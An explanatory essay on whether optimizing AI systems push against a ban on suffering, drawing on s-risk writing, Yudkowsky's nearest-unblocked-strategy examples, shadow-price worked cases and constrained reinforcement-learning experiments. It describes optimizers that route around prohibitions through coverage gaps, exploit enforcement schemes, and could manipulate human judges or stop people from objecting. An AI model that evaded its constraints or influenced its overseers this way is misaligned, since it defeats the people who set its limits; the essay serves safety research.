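# Whether Optimizers Push Against a Ban on Suffering

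## What a ban on suffering is, and how a search continues around a blocked option

A suffering prohibition is a rule that stops an AI system from adopting plans that would create suffering above a set limit, which may be zero. Some versions exclude these plans. Others subtract a heavy penalty from each plan's score, so that the system would choose one only for an enormous gain elsewhere. Writers on AI safety discuss these rules mostly as a safeguard for future systems far more capable than people, in case the rest of the design goes wrong.

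The rule matters most for optimizers. An optimizer is a system that searches over possible plans and picks the ones that score highest on its objective, which is the criterion for ranking plans or outcomes. A chess program is a narrow example. It searches over sequences of moves, and its objective is to win the game. The systems discussed here would search over actions in the world at large.

Any prohibition sorts plans into allowed and forbidden ones, and the line between them is its boundary. This line may not fall where suffering begins. The coverage gap is the set of states that contain suffering but that the rule allows, either as its designers wrote it or as the system learned it. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, describe one way for such a gap to open. Designers who consider only humans, or minds sufficiently like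 human ones, may build a system that is indifferent to suffering in every other mind, including those that exist only as software. How much a gap matters depends on whether the optimizer's search tends to lead into it or would reach it only by accident.

### Why people propose a ban

The concern behind the proposal is s-risk (suffering risk), which Sotala and Gloor define as a risk of severe suffering on a cosmic scale, far exceeding all the suffering in Earth's history. The scale comes from estimates of how many minds a spacefaring civilization could support. They cite a published figure of 10²⁵ minds around a single star, and the possibility of settling tens of millions of galaxies. If even a small fraction of those minds suffered severely, the total would far exceed all the suffering that atrocities and nature have caused so far. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, distinguishes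 incidental s-risks, the unintended consequences of pursuing large-scale goals, from harm that powerful agents inflict on purpose.

S-risk is distinct from extinction risk, though one event can be both. The wiki entry *Risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks)* gives the example of an AI that wipes out humanity and then simulates many suffering alien civilizations. An AI that wipes out humanity without creating such suffering poses only an extinction risk.

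The case for treating suffering separately starts from how much has to go right for a very good outcome. According to Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, the right group must build the system that gains a decisive lead over its competitors. That group must know how to give a system favourable values and have a satisfying description of those values. It may also need to get decision theory right and guard against many failures that are hard to anticipate. A mistake anywhere can spoil the result, but some failures are much worse than others. Someone who cares most about suffering may therefore do better to rule out the worst results than to help perfect the best one. Gloor thinks this is also easier, since it means avoiding a subset of outcomes instead of hitting one highly specific outcome. He calls such measures "fail-safe" in the sense that, if control fails, the system at least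 causes less suffering than it would have without them.

Sotala and Gloor put the claim more strongly a year later. They argue that human values are complex and fragile, so matching a system's goals to them may require getting a very large number of details right, whereas goals that only avoid suffering outcomes seem "much easier" to supply. Gloor also argues for making the concern explicit. Evolution has produced many sentient minds, which weakly suggests that some of the easiest ways to build a mind also produce a capacity for suffering. A system with no preference against suffering would create such minds for "even the slightest benefit" to its objective.

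Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, reached a related view in 2017 in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many entries on alignment. A hyperexistential risk is a risk of something worse than the quick death of everyone. Yudkowsky argues that most simple objectives, pursued without limit, would only kill people. A fate worse than death is much less likely because it requires a system that specifically aims for or identifies states of very low value, so designers can keep their systems far from it. He prefers to do this by leaving descriptions of the worst states out of an early system altogether, because if an objective spells out what is terrible, a single flipped sign could make the system pursue it. This approach is hard to reconcile with a ban on suffering, which has to contain at least some description of suffering.

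Gloor and Yudkowsky also implicitly disagree about how small the target is. In Gloor's scenarios, a system can fill galaxies with suffering even if causing suffering is not its goal, because the suffering arises in machinery it builds for other purposes.

An optimizer picks the highest-scoring plan in the permitted region, and even if that region is large, the plan may lie right beside its boundary. This is another problem for the claim that the worst outcomes are easy to avoid. The claim relies on there being many ways to avoid a bad subset and few ways to hit a single good point, which would be reassuring if a system picked its plan at random from those the rule allows.

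### The nearest unblocked strategy

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, also by Yudkowsky, describes how that can happen. Suppose a system's criterion ranks some plan *X* highest. The designers dislike *X* and add a penalty *P* that they think covers every plan of its kind. The search then runs again with the same criterion, except that plans covered by *P* now score badly. The criterion still favors the features that made *X* rank highest, so the new winner may well be *X*′, the plan most similar to *X* that does not trigger *P*.

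Yudkowsky's main example is a system whose objective is human happiness, written as a function of human brain states. At first it tells jokes, organizes files and helps landladies take out the garbage. Encouraged, the programmers give it more computing power. Its options grow to include heroin, and it starts to plan how to give the drug to people. The programmers notice in time and add a penalty of 100 units for administering heroin, the first in a series of patches.

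| The programmers penalize | The next plan |
|---|---|
| The AI administering heroin to humans | Administer cocaine |
| Cocaine, marijuana and the rest of the current schedule of prohibited drugs | Research a new happiness drug that is not on the list |
| The AI forcibly administering any psychoactive drug | Build an external system to administer heroin |
| Machine systems in general forcibly administering heroin | Pay humans to administer it |
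| Anyone giving people happiness-producing drugs against their will, with an exception for the nicer parts of psychiatric hospitals | Run an advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use |
| AIs persuading humans to use drugs | Help landladies take out the garbage |

The last row looks like success. The system then becomes capable enough to prevent anyone from editing it, and it finds the option of altering human brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates while it looks after the twitching bodies.

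Each new plan changes the feature the latest penalty targets (the substance, the agent, the consent of the recipient) and keeps the feature the objective rewards, a brain in a state that counts as happy. In Yudkowsky's notation, the objective in round *i* is *U*ᵢ and the penalty is *P*ᵢ, so the next objective is *U*ᵢ₊₁ = *U*ᵢ + *P*ᵢ, with *P*ᵢ negative on the plans the programmers want to exclude. The system settles on something acceptable under *U*ᵢ₊₁ until its space of options expands, then moves to a plan close to the old one, with the smallest adjustment that evades *P*ᵢ. Good behaviour after a patch is weak evidence that the patch works, because the system may not have found the next option yet.

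The story is a thought experiment that rests on many assumptions. Many of them make the programmers' task easier: they can see the plans in advance, the system does not deceive them, and for a long time it lets them edit its objective. They still lose, but other assumptions make that outcome more likely, above all that each patch is narrow and that the underlying objective never changes.

Yudkowsky expects the pattern only when three conditions hold. First, the system must be a consequentialist, meaning it chooses actions for their consequences, or it must run some other search that can find a substitute meeting the criterion that originally promoted the blocked plan. Second, the domain must be rich enough that nobody can be sure they have described all the relevant plans similar to the blocked one. Third, the designers must lack a complete specification of what they value in that domain.

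In noughts and crosses, which is not a rich domain, a program's objective can forbid the centre square without needing further patches. A person can check all nine squares, and none of the others plays almost like the centre while escaping the definition of "centre". Chess is far too large for that kind of check, but it has an exact definition of a won position, and a program that uses this definition doesn't need an endless series of patches to tell it which moves are good. Yudkowsky contrasts such a program with a weak early one that keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board. If that move were forbidden, the weak program might throw its queen onto the left edge for the same strange reasons.

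A ban on suffering probably meets the conditions about the domain and the specification. The space of possible minds is at least as rich as the space of drugs, and Sotala and Gloor treat the requirements for consciousness and suffering as a major open question. Arbital gives the example of "poisonous", a single word for a set of molecules with a very complicated shape. "Suffering" may be a similar word. If so, excluding only suffering requires a great deal of information, and a handful of labelled examples would leave much of it out. For this reason, Yudkowsky would rather have a system choose from a conservative list of permitted strategies than from every conceivable strategy except those on a forbidden list.

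He points to people who obey the letter of a law and defeat its purpose. After a profitable scheme is banned, a similar scheme that is just within the law often appears. He admits that people make poor analogies for algorithms. A reader's comment under Stuart Armstrong's post *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives an example with an actual program. It quotes Douglas Lenat on Eurisko, his program for discovering strategies, which designed fleets for a naval war game. The rules required each fleet to hold back a minimum share of its tonnage as fuel tenders. Eurisko assigned warships to that role, and moderately damaged ships at the front traded places with them. The tournament directors slowed this exchange from 1982 on. Lenat said the new rules opened more loopholes than they closed, including one in which a damaged ship sank itself to avoid reducing the fleet's agility.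 This is an anecdote about a game, but it suggests that "nearest" is the least accurate word in the name, because a search blocked from one option moves to the best remaining option, which need not resemble the first.

Armstrong's own post considers a possible remedy. A cleaning robot knocks over a white vase, and its owner forbids it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one and a red one, and the list of prohibitions grows. Ideally, the robot would learn from the first few prohibitions what they have in common and stop breaking vases. Armstrong leaves open whether this works for harder concepts, and worries that the system might learn to manipulate the human instead. One commenter adds that this kind of learning succeeds when the intended rule is also the simpler one. "Do not break vases" is simpler than "do not break white vases", but it is much less clear that "do not cause suffering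 in any mind" is simpler than "do not make animals cry out".

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, raised a different objection in the comments on Arbital. He agreed with most of the analysis, but for that reason expected that nobody sensible would build a system to maximize a stated quantity with ad hoc exclusions, a design he thought "looks totally doomed". Yudkowsky replied that they perhaps differed over whether advanced systems will take "the maximum of anything over a rich space". The argument depends on a system taking such a maximum, so it has little bearing on systems that don't.

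Arbital's *Edge instantiation* describes the related idea that a maximizer's best plan tends to lie at an extreme of the space of possible plans. Bill Hibbard suggested giving AIs the goal of making humans smile. Yudkowsky answered that a powerful system would fill the reachable universe with microscopic smiley faces, because making the faces as small as possible allows the most of them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell observes more generally that maximizing some aspects of a solution tends to push the unconstrained aspects to extreme values. Banning one extreme usually moves the maximum to another. In a second example, an agent told to fill a cauldron floods the workplace, so its designers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material. It then builds subagents, systems that carry out part of its plan, and they flood the workplace for it. A system that only aims for "good enough"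 can behave the same way if even one stage of its reasoning ranks candidates and prefers the top one.

The smiles become extremely small because smaller faces leave material for more of them. Heroin returns in a disguised form because it produces the brain states that the objective rewards. In both cases, the objective already gave the system a reason to choose the unwanted thing. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* argues that the banned behaviour probably had high value, since the AI was attempting it, and that other high-value plans are therefore likely to be close to it.

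Designers usually write a ban on suffering in advance, because the outcome would be terrible. But people finding an outcome terrible is no evidence that it scores well on a machine's objective. If it does not score well, the ban removes no plan that the system would have chosen, and relaxing the ban slightly would not raise the best score the system can reach. Gloor notes that none of his scenarios for an uncontrolled AI has the system directly optimizing for things that contain large amounts of suffering. He expects suffering, if at all, in what the system builds along the way, such as worker robots and simulations, or in war with rival systems. The precondition about search assumes that the banned option scores well. The drug example clearly meets that assumption, but a ban on suffering may not, depending on whether any plausible objective gives value to something that suffering supplies.

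## When a ban costs the optimizer something

Economists and engineers have a standard way to measure whether a rule limits an optimizer. They compare the best score the optimizer can reach under the rule with the best score it could reach under a slightly looser one. If the two scores are equal, optimization creates no pressure against the rule.

### The shadow price of a cap

Let *s* be the amount of suffering in a plan, and let *U*(*s*) be the highest score that any plan with that amount can reach. Plans differ in countless other ways, but only the best plan at each level of suffering matters here. The prohibition sets a cap *k*, and the optimizer's task is to

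maximize *U*(*s*), with *s* no lower than 0 and no higher than *k*.

Raising the cap can't lower the best attainable score, because every plan the old cap allowed is still available. It may increase the score, and the shadow price is the rate at which the score rises with the cap. At a shadow price of 2, raising the cap by 0.01 adds about 0.02 to the best score.

Take a cap of *k* = 1 and an objective for which suffering is useful up to a point:

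*U*(*s*) = 10 + 4*s* − *s*²

The score is 10 with no suffering, 13 at *s* = 1 and 14 at *s* = 2, after which it falls. Without a cap, the optimizer would choose *s* = 2. With the cap, it chooses *s* = 1, the maximum allowed, and scores 13. The slope of the curve there is 4 − 2*s* = 2, so the shadow price is 2. Raising the cap to 1.1 would raise the score to 13.19, a gain of 0.19 for an extra 0.1 of suffering. This is slightly less than the predicted 0.2 because the curve flattens as *s* grows.

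Now take an objective that suffering only hurts, perhaps because producing it uses up material with better uses:

*U*(*s*) = 10 − 3*s*

The best plan has *s* = 0 and scores 10. A cap of 1.1 or 100 would change neither figure, so the shadow price is zero.

Both cases satisfy a condition from optimization theory called complementary slackness, under which the slack (the unused room under the cap, *k* − *s*) multiplied by the shadow price equals zero. A little more room is therefore worth something to the optimizer only if it has already used all the room it has. The first optimizer has no slack and a shadow price of 2, while the second has a slack of 1 and a shadow price of zero.

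The condition also allows both quantities to be zero at once, which can happen under a total ban on suffering. When *k* = 0, the only option is *s* = 0, so both optimizers choose it and score 10.

| Objective | Cap | Suffering in the best plan | Best score | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 4*s* − *s*² | none | 2 | 14 | – |
| 10 + 4*s* − *s*² | 1 | 1 | 13 | 2 |
| 10 + 4*s* − *s*² | 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
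| 10 − 3*s* | none | 0 | 10 | – |
| 10 − 3*s* | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 − 3*s* | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Under a total ban, an observer who sees only the chosen plan and its score can't tell the two optimizers apart. Both are on the boundary, but only the first is under pressure there. To detect that pressure, the observer would have to know the objective or see what happens when the cap moves. Raising the cap to *k* = 0.1 increases the first optimizer's score to 10.39 and leaves the second's at 10.

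An optimizer may cause suffering even when a cap on suffering doesn't lower its best possible score. If the score were 10 at every level of suffering, the optimizer might choose any amount up to the cap, because its objective would rank them all equally. If raising the cap would increase the best possible score even slightly, a system that always takes the maximum would cause more suffering once the cap was raised.

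The shadow price also measures only the effect of small changes to the cap. Suppose every plan with less than 5 units of suffering scores 10 and every plan with 5 or more scores 14. Under a cap of 1, the shadow price is zero because raising the cap to 1.1 would not improve the best score. But the ban as a whole lowers the best score by 4 points, so if the rule misclassified a plan with 6 units of suffering as harmless, the optimizer would choose it. For mistakes of that kind, the better measure is the difference between the best score without the ban and the best score with it.

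### What draws a search into a coverage gap

So far the rule has measured suffering correctly. Suppose instead that it has a coverage gap, and that the optimizer has three plans. Plan A scores 14 and contains suffering, and the rule bans it. Plan B is almost the same as A and scores 13.5. It also contains suffering, but the rule fails to catch it. Plan C contains no suffering and scores 12.

The rule makes the optimizer switch from A to B, which scores 1.5 points more than C. The designers meant the rule to force a switch from A to C, which would have lowered the score by 2 points. The rule they wrote lowers it by half a point and prevents little or no suffering.

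Now suppose C scores 15. The optimizer picks C with or without the ban. The gap is as wide as before and still contains plan B, but the optimizer doesn't pick B because C scores higher. This holds only while C has the highest score. If a shortage of some material cut C's score to 13, A would lead again, and with A banned, the optimizer would pick B.

In the first version, the search reaches the gap because B keeps A's score. How likely a neighbour is to keep the score depends on where the score comes from. If suffering contributes nothing to A's 14 points, a version of A without the suffering may well also score about 14, and then the ban does not particularly favour B. If suffering contributes some of the points, B keeps points that every harmless version of A loses. If B had scored 16, the ban would have played no part. The optimizer would have chosen B from the start, and the suffering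 would have resulted from the gap without any search for a way around the rule.

### Blocking plans outright

Designers can impose a ban in several ways, and the choice affects what the pressure can do. The most direct is a hard constraint, which removes forbidden plans from the search whatever they would score. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) discusses such rules as side-constraints. It argues for blocking an action instead of attaching a large negative reward to it, because later rewards can make up for a negative one. An agent that loses 100 points for a forbidden step and gains 150 afterwards still comes out ahead, whereas a block rules out the step however much the agent would gain. Errors in the agent's picture of the world can make a penalty even less reliable, for instance if the agent overestimates what the step will bring.

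The disadvantage, according to Leike and colleagues, is that people have to understand which actions can lead to an unacceptable outcome, and in some domains they might need other AI systems to help them. Listing the bad outcomes isn't enough, because a system can make one unavoidable while everything still looks fine. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) handles this with the viability kernel, a concept from control theory that means the set of all states from which failure can still be avoided forever. A satellite that is drifting outward too fast to stop has already left the viability kernel, even if it is still in radio range. A ban on suffering would likewise have to cover states from which suffering can no longer be prevented. For example, a system that has sent out self-copying machines it cannot recall may be in such a state before it has caused any suffering.

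A hard constraint doesn't lower the shadow price. The first optimizer in the table would gain 4 points per unit from a looser ban, whether its designers block the forbidden plans or penalize them. Blocking prevents the optimizer from choosing any plan that the rule identifies as a violation, however large the gain, but a violation that the rule misses would still raise the optimizer's score as much as it would without the block.

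*SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposal for building rules into AI agents as checks on each action, gives a small illustration. In a simulated purchasing task, the system broke no hard constraints when the checks were exact. When the simulation added errors to the checks, the remaining violations grew with the error rate, not with the number of opportunities for a violation. This result is encouraging for random errors. But an optimizer under pressure wouldn't encounter errors at random, because it ranks plans by score, and high-scoring plans that the checks wrongly allowed would rise to the top of the ranking.

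### How large a penalty has to be

Designers can use a finite penalty instead of blocking. In the first worked case, suppose they replace the cap of 1 with a penalty of *p* points for each unit of suffering above 1. With *p* = 1, the penalty is too small. The optimizer goes to *s* = 1.5, where it scores 13.75 and loses half a point to the penalty, leaving 13.25, which is more than the 13 it would get by stopping at 1. With *p* = 2 or more, it stops at 1. The smallest *p* that works is therefore 2, which equals the shadow price. With the second objective, 10 − 3*s*, the optimizer stays below 1 even without a penalty.

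Massiani and colleagues prove a related result for systems that act over time. They subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the system enters a set of failure states. If a system that can no longer avoid failure always fails within some fixed time, there is a finite threshold above which the best behaviour under the penalty is also the best behaviour under a strict ban. Above this threshold, every optimal policy avoids failure wherever it is avoidable and does as well as the best safe alternative. A penalty far above the threshold does no harm in theory, but in practice very large penalties can hamper exploration and make the calculation unstable.

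In one of their examples, a robot drives at a speed of 0.2 on a shelf 1 unit long. It loses 1 point per unit of time while driving, loses nothing once it reaches the far end, and gains 1 point per unit of time while falling off the near end. When it hits the ground, it breaks and incurs the penalty. The robot discounts future points, so a point one time unit away is worth about 0.37 of a point now.

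At the near edge, the robot can either drive to the far end, which is worth −0.99 in total, or fall. A fall that lasts one time unit is worth 0.63 minus 0.37 times the penalty. The two options are equal at a penalty of about 4.4, and any larger penalty keeps the robot on the shelf. If the fall lasts five time units, the robot counts less than a hundredth of the penalty when it decides, and the threshold rises to about 295. The required penalty grows exponentially with the ratio of the time to failure to the system's own time horizon. A ban on suffering would therefore need an enormous penalty to restrain a short-sighted system if the suffering came long after the decision that made it unavoidable.

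In a simulation from the same paper, a satellite fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range, and the reward is varied. When the only reward is 1 point for resting at the right position, the ban holds with any positive penalty, or even none. A second reward function gives 1 point for being near the right position at any speed, so the satellite can earn the point while already moving too fast to be saved. Making the ban hold everywhere then requires a penalty of 111. A third function takes points away for high speed and for using the thruster, which raises the required penalty to 136.

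The first two results match the worked cases, since the penalty makes a difference only when the reward favours forbidden states. In the third, the forbidden region contains no reward, but staying safe keeps lowering the score, and failure stops the losses. An optimizer can therefore push against a ban because the allowed plans score badly, even if nothing about the forbidden ones raises the score.

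These guarantees apply only to systems without randomness and to bans on all avoidable failure. The paper leaves open whether they still hold when a neural network approximates the calculation. A rule that tolerates some failure behaves differently. In the paper's example, an agent can stay put for 0 points or take a forbidden step for 1 point, and its designers want it to take the step at most one time in ten. The agent always takes the step if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every frequency scores the same, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to respect the limit.

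The theorem also assumes that the penalty covers the right states. Plan B has no penalty, so raising the penalty on plan A from 10 points to 10 million leaves B's score at 13.5.

### When a violation is only a possibility

Most real plans carry some chance of a violation, neither zero nor one. Besanson uses a simple case to argue that finite penalties can't generally replace hard constraints. A safe action earns nothing. A risky action earns a gain *G* most of the time, but with probability *ε* it causes a violation and incurs a penalty *M*. The risky action has the higher expected score when

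(1 − *ε*)*G* − *εM* > 0, that is, when *ε* < *G*/(*G* + *M*).

With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 999, the optimizer does better on average by taking the risky action whenever the chance of a violation is below one in a thousand. A larger penalty lowers that threshold but never brings it to zero.

This argument depends on the designers fixing the penalty before the system searches through plans with every level of risk. If they knew the chance of a violation in advance, they could always pick a penalty large enough to deter it. The argument doesn't contradict *Safe Value Functions* because, in that paper, a plan either fails or doesn't.

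Besanson concludes that a hard constraint should forbid any policy with a violation probability above zero. Taken literally, that would stop almost everything, because practically every action carries at least a negligible risk, as Bajgar and Horenovsky (2022) point out in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*. They set the tolerable risk extremely low but above zero "to avoid paralysis". They base their safety constraint on negative human rights, which protect people from harmful interference. The system estimates how likely a plan is to violate a right and how serious the violation would be. It blocks plans above the risk threshold and subtracts an expected penalty from the score of those below it.

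The article also suggests a penalty of *R*/*p*, where *R* is the maximum reward the system could get from its task and *p* is the tolerated chance of a violation. (The article describes *p* as the chance that the system respects the right, but the formula makes sense only with the definition used here.) With a maximum reward of 100 and a tolerance of one in a thousand, the penalty is 100,000 points. A plan with more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of a violation then has an expected penalty above 100, which is more than the system could gain from the task.

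This way of protecting the ban works only if the task reward has an upper limit. Maximizing the number of happy descendants of the system's owner, for example, has no such limit. Designers could add one by compressing the scale, so that 100 descendants count as 90 points and 1,000 as 99, but that would change the task. An owner may prefer a 25% chance of 1,000 descendants to a 50% chance of 100, but the system would choose the second option because it is worth 45 points on the compressed scale and the first is worth about 25.

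A ban on suffering also involves small probabilities because nobody can be sure which processes suffer. A system may estimate a one-in-ten-thousand chance that a certain kind of software has bad experiences. If the software is useful, a finite penalty may be too small to stop the system from running it, even though there could be billions of copies and all of them would suffer if the software does have bad experiences. A strict ban on any such risk would probably also rule out a large share of ordinary computing.

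### Training on the task and the penalty together

Bajgar and Horenovsky also propose a principle they call "No Adversarial Optimization", under which a system should not put strong optimization pressure into overcoming its own safeguards. They warn against training a system on its task alone while a fixed, separate component vetoes some of its plans. Plans that get past the veto then earn full reward, so the planning part of the system treats the veto like any other obstacle. They would rather build the ban into the training objective, by training the system on a single total that includes the task reward and the safety penalty.

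A task-only planner keeps ranking A first, at 14, and the veto blocks it each time. A system trained on the combined total subtracts the penalty from A's 14, leaving, say, 4, and so no longer favors it. This is an improvement, but the system chooses C over B only if it has learned to penalize B as well. Otherwise B still scores 13.5 on the combined total, and the system chooses it, just as a system with a veto would.

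Bajgar and Horenovsky acknowledge that a nearest unblocked strategy could still appear. To address this, they propose expressing the ban in general values instead of narrow technical rules, and letting the human judges who decide what counts as a violation increase the penalty later if they discover long-term harm or deception. They also acknowledge that their scheme gives the system an incentive to influence those judges so that they find its behaviour acceptable, and they describe this as one of the main open challenges for the proposal. They sketch a possible solution in which a random draw decides whether the system carries out a plan. If it does, people check how accurately it predicted the consequences. If it doesn't, a later and more capable panel judges the plan from the prediction, and the plan can't have affected the panel because it was never carried out.

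Current rights would also leave much suffering uncovered. According to the paper, the framework could include animals and digital minds, but it builds on international consensus, which doesn't currently extend to non-human sentient beings.

### When enforcement creates the incentive

In all of these designs the pressure comes from the task. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which it came from the enforcement. The researchers trained a simulated four-legged robot with an arm to reach for targets on rough ground under lunar gravity, with limits on its speed, joint forces, foot impacts and so on. To enforce the limits, they used an existing method that reduces the robot's reward when it breaks one. A violation of size *δ*, on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplies the reward at that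 step and all later rewards by 1 − *δ*. The researchers capped *δ* at 0.25 for minor limits. For the gravest violations, such as a fall, *δ* is 1 and the robot gets no further reward.

The method works as intended if every reward is positive. But designers commonly include negative terms too, such as a penalty for using a lot of power, and the cut-off shrinks these by the same factor. When the total for a step is negative, breaking a limit therefore improves the score, and the worst violations improve it most. Suppose the robot gains 2 points for its task and loses 3 for power use, a total of −1. Breaking a minor limit raises the total to −0.75, and breaking a grave one raises it to zero.

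According to the paper, the quantities designers often penalize tend to rise together with the ones they limit. Fast, forceful movements use more power and also exceed the limits on speed and force. A penalty on power therefore weakens just when the robot is moving in the way the penalty should discourage.

The size of this effect depends on the balance between rewards and penalties. If the robot receives 5 points in rewards and loses 3 in penalties, a minor violation takes its total from 2 down to 1.5. It still loses by breaking the limit, but less than it would if the penalties stayed whole. A violation raises the robot's expected total only where expected penalties exceed expected rewards. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues derived the problem from the formula. Their comparison runs remove some of the constraints but don't restore the penalties, so they don't measure how often the problem would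 have arisen in training.

Their solution is to make every term positive. Instead of a penalty for high power use, the robot gets a bonus that is largest at zero power and shrinks toward zero as power rises. Cutting off the reward can then only lower the robot's total. The ordinary kind of pressure remains. The farthest targets are 2.5 metres away, and the robot has 10 seconds to reach them with a speed limit of 0.25 metres per second, so a slightly higher limit would help it. The trained robot exceeded the limit 11.58% of the time. The limit on hip torque appears not to have reduced its reward, since a robot trained without any of the minor limits exceeded it just as rarely, 0.003% of the time.

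The −1 example qualifies the claim that a ban comes under pressure only if the objective values something that the banned states supply. Violating the ban didn't help the lunar robot with its task, but the enforcement made a violation useful by giving the robot relief from a penalty. A rule that switched a system off as soon as it caused suffering could have the same effect if the system's expected score from continuing was negative. A calculation of the shadow price therefore has to include the means of enforcement as well as the task.

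### Learning what a ban is for

Training on a combined total helps only if the penalty for plan A carries over to plan B. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* aims for this by proposing that a system learn what its prohibitions have in common. Armstrong hopes the system will generalize further than from a rule about white vases to a rule about all vases. Given prohibitions such as "Don't vacuum the cat", "Don't use bleach on paintings" and a rule against obeying drunk people, it might infer that it shouldn't imprison small children.

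The three plans show roughly how much learning this takes. Plan B leads plan C by 1.5 points, so if the penalty on A is 10 points, C wins when the learned rule treats B as more than 15% as bad as A. A rough sense of similarity would be enough. One commenter on Armstrong's post gives a reason to expect at least that much. Neural networks tend to fit smooth functions first, so actions that are close together should receive similar penalties. A system that is unsure of its reward would then have reason to avoid an action close to a heavily penalized one. The commenter doesn't know whether this holds for systems with far greater capacity.

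The learned rule needs to be accurate only about plans that outscore the best harmless one, which makes the designers' task easier. If C scores 15, the system can be quite wrong about what suffering is and still make the same choice.

When C scores 12, though, a rich space of plans contains many plans like B. The optimizer picks the plan with the highest combined total, which favours plans that keep A's useful features but lack the features the learned rule relies on. Whether the learning succeeds depends on what those features are, and for suffering they may well be the wrong ones, such as the crying out that often comes with it. A plan to run software that suffers without any outward sign would then keep its full score.

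Another commenter describes a similar problem with rewards that people give by pressing a button. The simplest explanation of all the data is often that reward comes from the button. Armstrong's more ambitious list has the same weakness. Its examples involving cats, paintings and drunk people have little in common except that somebody would object to the behaviour in question. A system might infer that it should do nothing people would object to on reflection, but it could also infer from the same list that it should prevent people from objecting.

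A third commenter thinks the worry is artificial, because a child who gets told off for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that breaking the others is allowed, and a system with human-level understanding wouldn't either. That may be right about understanding, but a capable system could know exactly what its designers meant by a ban and still choose plan B if its objective counts only what the ban covers. The proposal works only if the objective also counts the purpose the system infers.

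Leike and colleagues are more hopeful about learning of this kind in general. They assume that a system can learn people's intentions accurately enough, partly because machine learning has done well with other fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, when it had enough labelled examples. But they also reproduce a result in which researchers trained a model to predict the reward in an Atari game, stopped updating it, and then trained a new agent to maximize the predicted reward. The predicted reward kept rising while the agent's actual score in the game collapsed. Continued feedback lets people correct such errors as they appear.

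Correcting a system after it has caused suffering is too late for whoever suffered. Leike and colleagues suggest that people could instead give feedback on hypothetical situations, perhaps described in words, because generated scenes of situations no agent has visited might leave out important details. A system could then learn about terrible outcomes without causing any. This would still require people who can give the right answer. Nearly everyone can do so for cats and dogs, but no one yet knows how to label the examples for a new kind of artificial mind.

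## Experiments in which a rule conflicts with the reward

None of the following experiments involves suffering. Their rules protect simulated vases, patient records, payment procedures and the written specifications of programs, so the results can't show whether any objective would favour suffering. The experiments can test the more general claim that an optimizer pushes against a rule when, and only when, its reward favours breaking it. That claim applies whatever the rule protects, so the results bear on a ban on suffering, but only on what would happen if suffering raised the reward.

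Researchers can test whether an agent pushes against a rule when the rule conflicts with its reward by setting up that conflict. To test whether the agent does so only when there is a conflict, they also need a matching task in which it could break the same rule but would gain nothing by it.

### A price learned in training

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect reward. In the constrained version, the designers record costs separately from the reward, and the agent has to keep its average cost below a limit. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is an early set of simulated tasks for this kind of training. A robot moves to a goal, presses buttons or pushes a box in an area with danger zones, fragile vases and moving obstacles. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, reports experiments with episodes of 1,000 time steps.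 Each step with an unsafe interaction adds 1 to the cost, and the average cost per episode may not exceed 25.

Ray and his co-authors also trained agents on the reward alone, to check that the tasks weren't "trivially" safe. These agents earned high rewards by taking unsafe actions, so the rule and the reward did conflict.

To enforce the limit, the researchers mostly used Lagrangian methods, which subtract *λ* points from the reward for each unit of cost and adjust *λ*, the multiplier, as training goes on. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a page of documentation for a software library, gives the usual update:

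new *λ* = max(*λ* + *η*(*J* − *d*), 0)

Here *J* is the agent's average cost, *d* is the limit and *η* is the step size. With a limit of 25 and *η* = 0.01, an average cost of 40 raises *λ* by 0.15, and one of 15 lowers it by 0.1, though never below zero. The multiplier can therefore settle at a positive value only if the average cost settles at the limit, just as a shadow price can be positive only when there is no slack. Once training has settled, *λ* is an estimate of that price. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it "a learned price of constraint violation".

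The results below are averages over the 18 Safety Gym environments with hazards. PPO and TRPO are standard training algorithms, and CPO is an older constrained method that recalculates its penalty at each update. Both columns are scaled so that unconstrained PPO equals 1.

| Training method | Reward | Cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO, no constraint | 1.09 | 1.13 |
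| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 0.24 | 0.026 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.33 | 0.018 |

The methods that came closest to staying within the limit lost most of the reward, and they lost more where the hazards were denser. PPO with a multiplier earned 35% of the unconstrained reward in the easier environments and 13% in the harder ones.

These losses probably overstate how much reward the rule itself takes away. A four-legged robot trained with PPO and a multiplier earned no reward, although the same robot learned to move well without a constraint. Ray and colleagues conclude that the algorithms struggled to learn safe walking. The shadow price refers to the best score attainable under the limit, which may be far higher than the trained robot's score.

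The agents with a multiplier came close to complying, but the table doesn't show whether their costs settled at the limit. The last column counts only cost above 25, so a run that ended at 24 and a run that ended at 5 would both contribute zero.

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes costs and multipliers that swing up and down throughout training, which is a reason not to expect either to stay steady. The ordinary update adds up past excesses. When the cost first drops back to the limit, *λ* is still high because of the earlier violations, and it pushes the cost well below the limit before *λ* itself comes down. By then *λ* may be too low to prevent the next rise. Stooke and colleagues used a method from control engineering to make the multiplier also respond to the current excess and to how fast the cost is changing.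 In one task with the four-legged robot and a limit of 200, this damped the swings and kept the robot within the limit.

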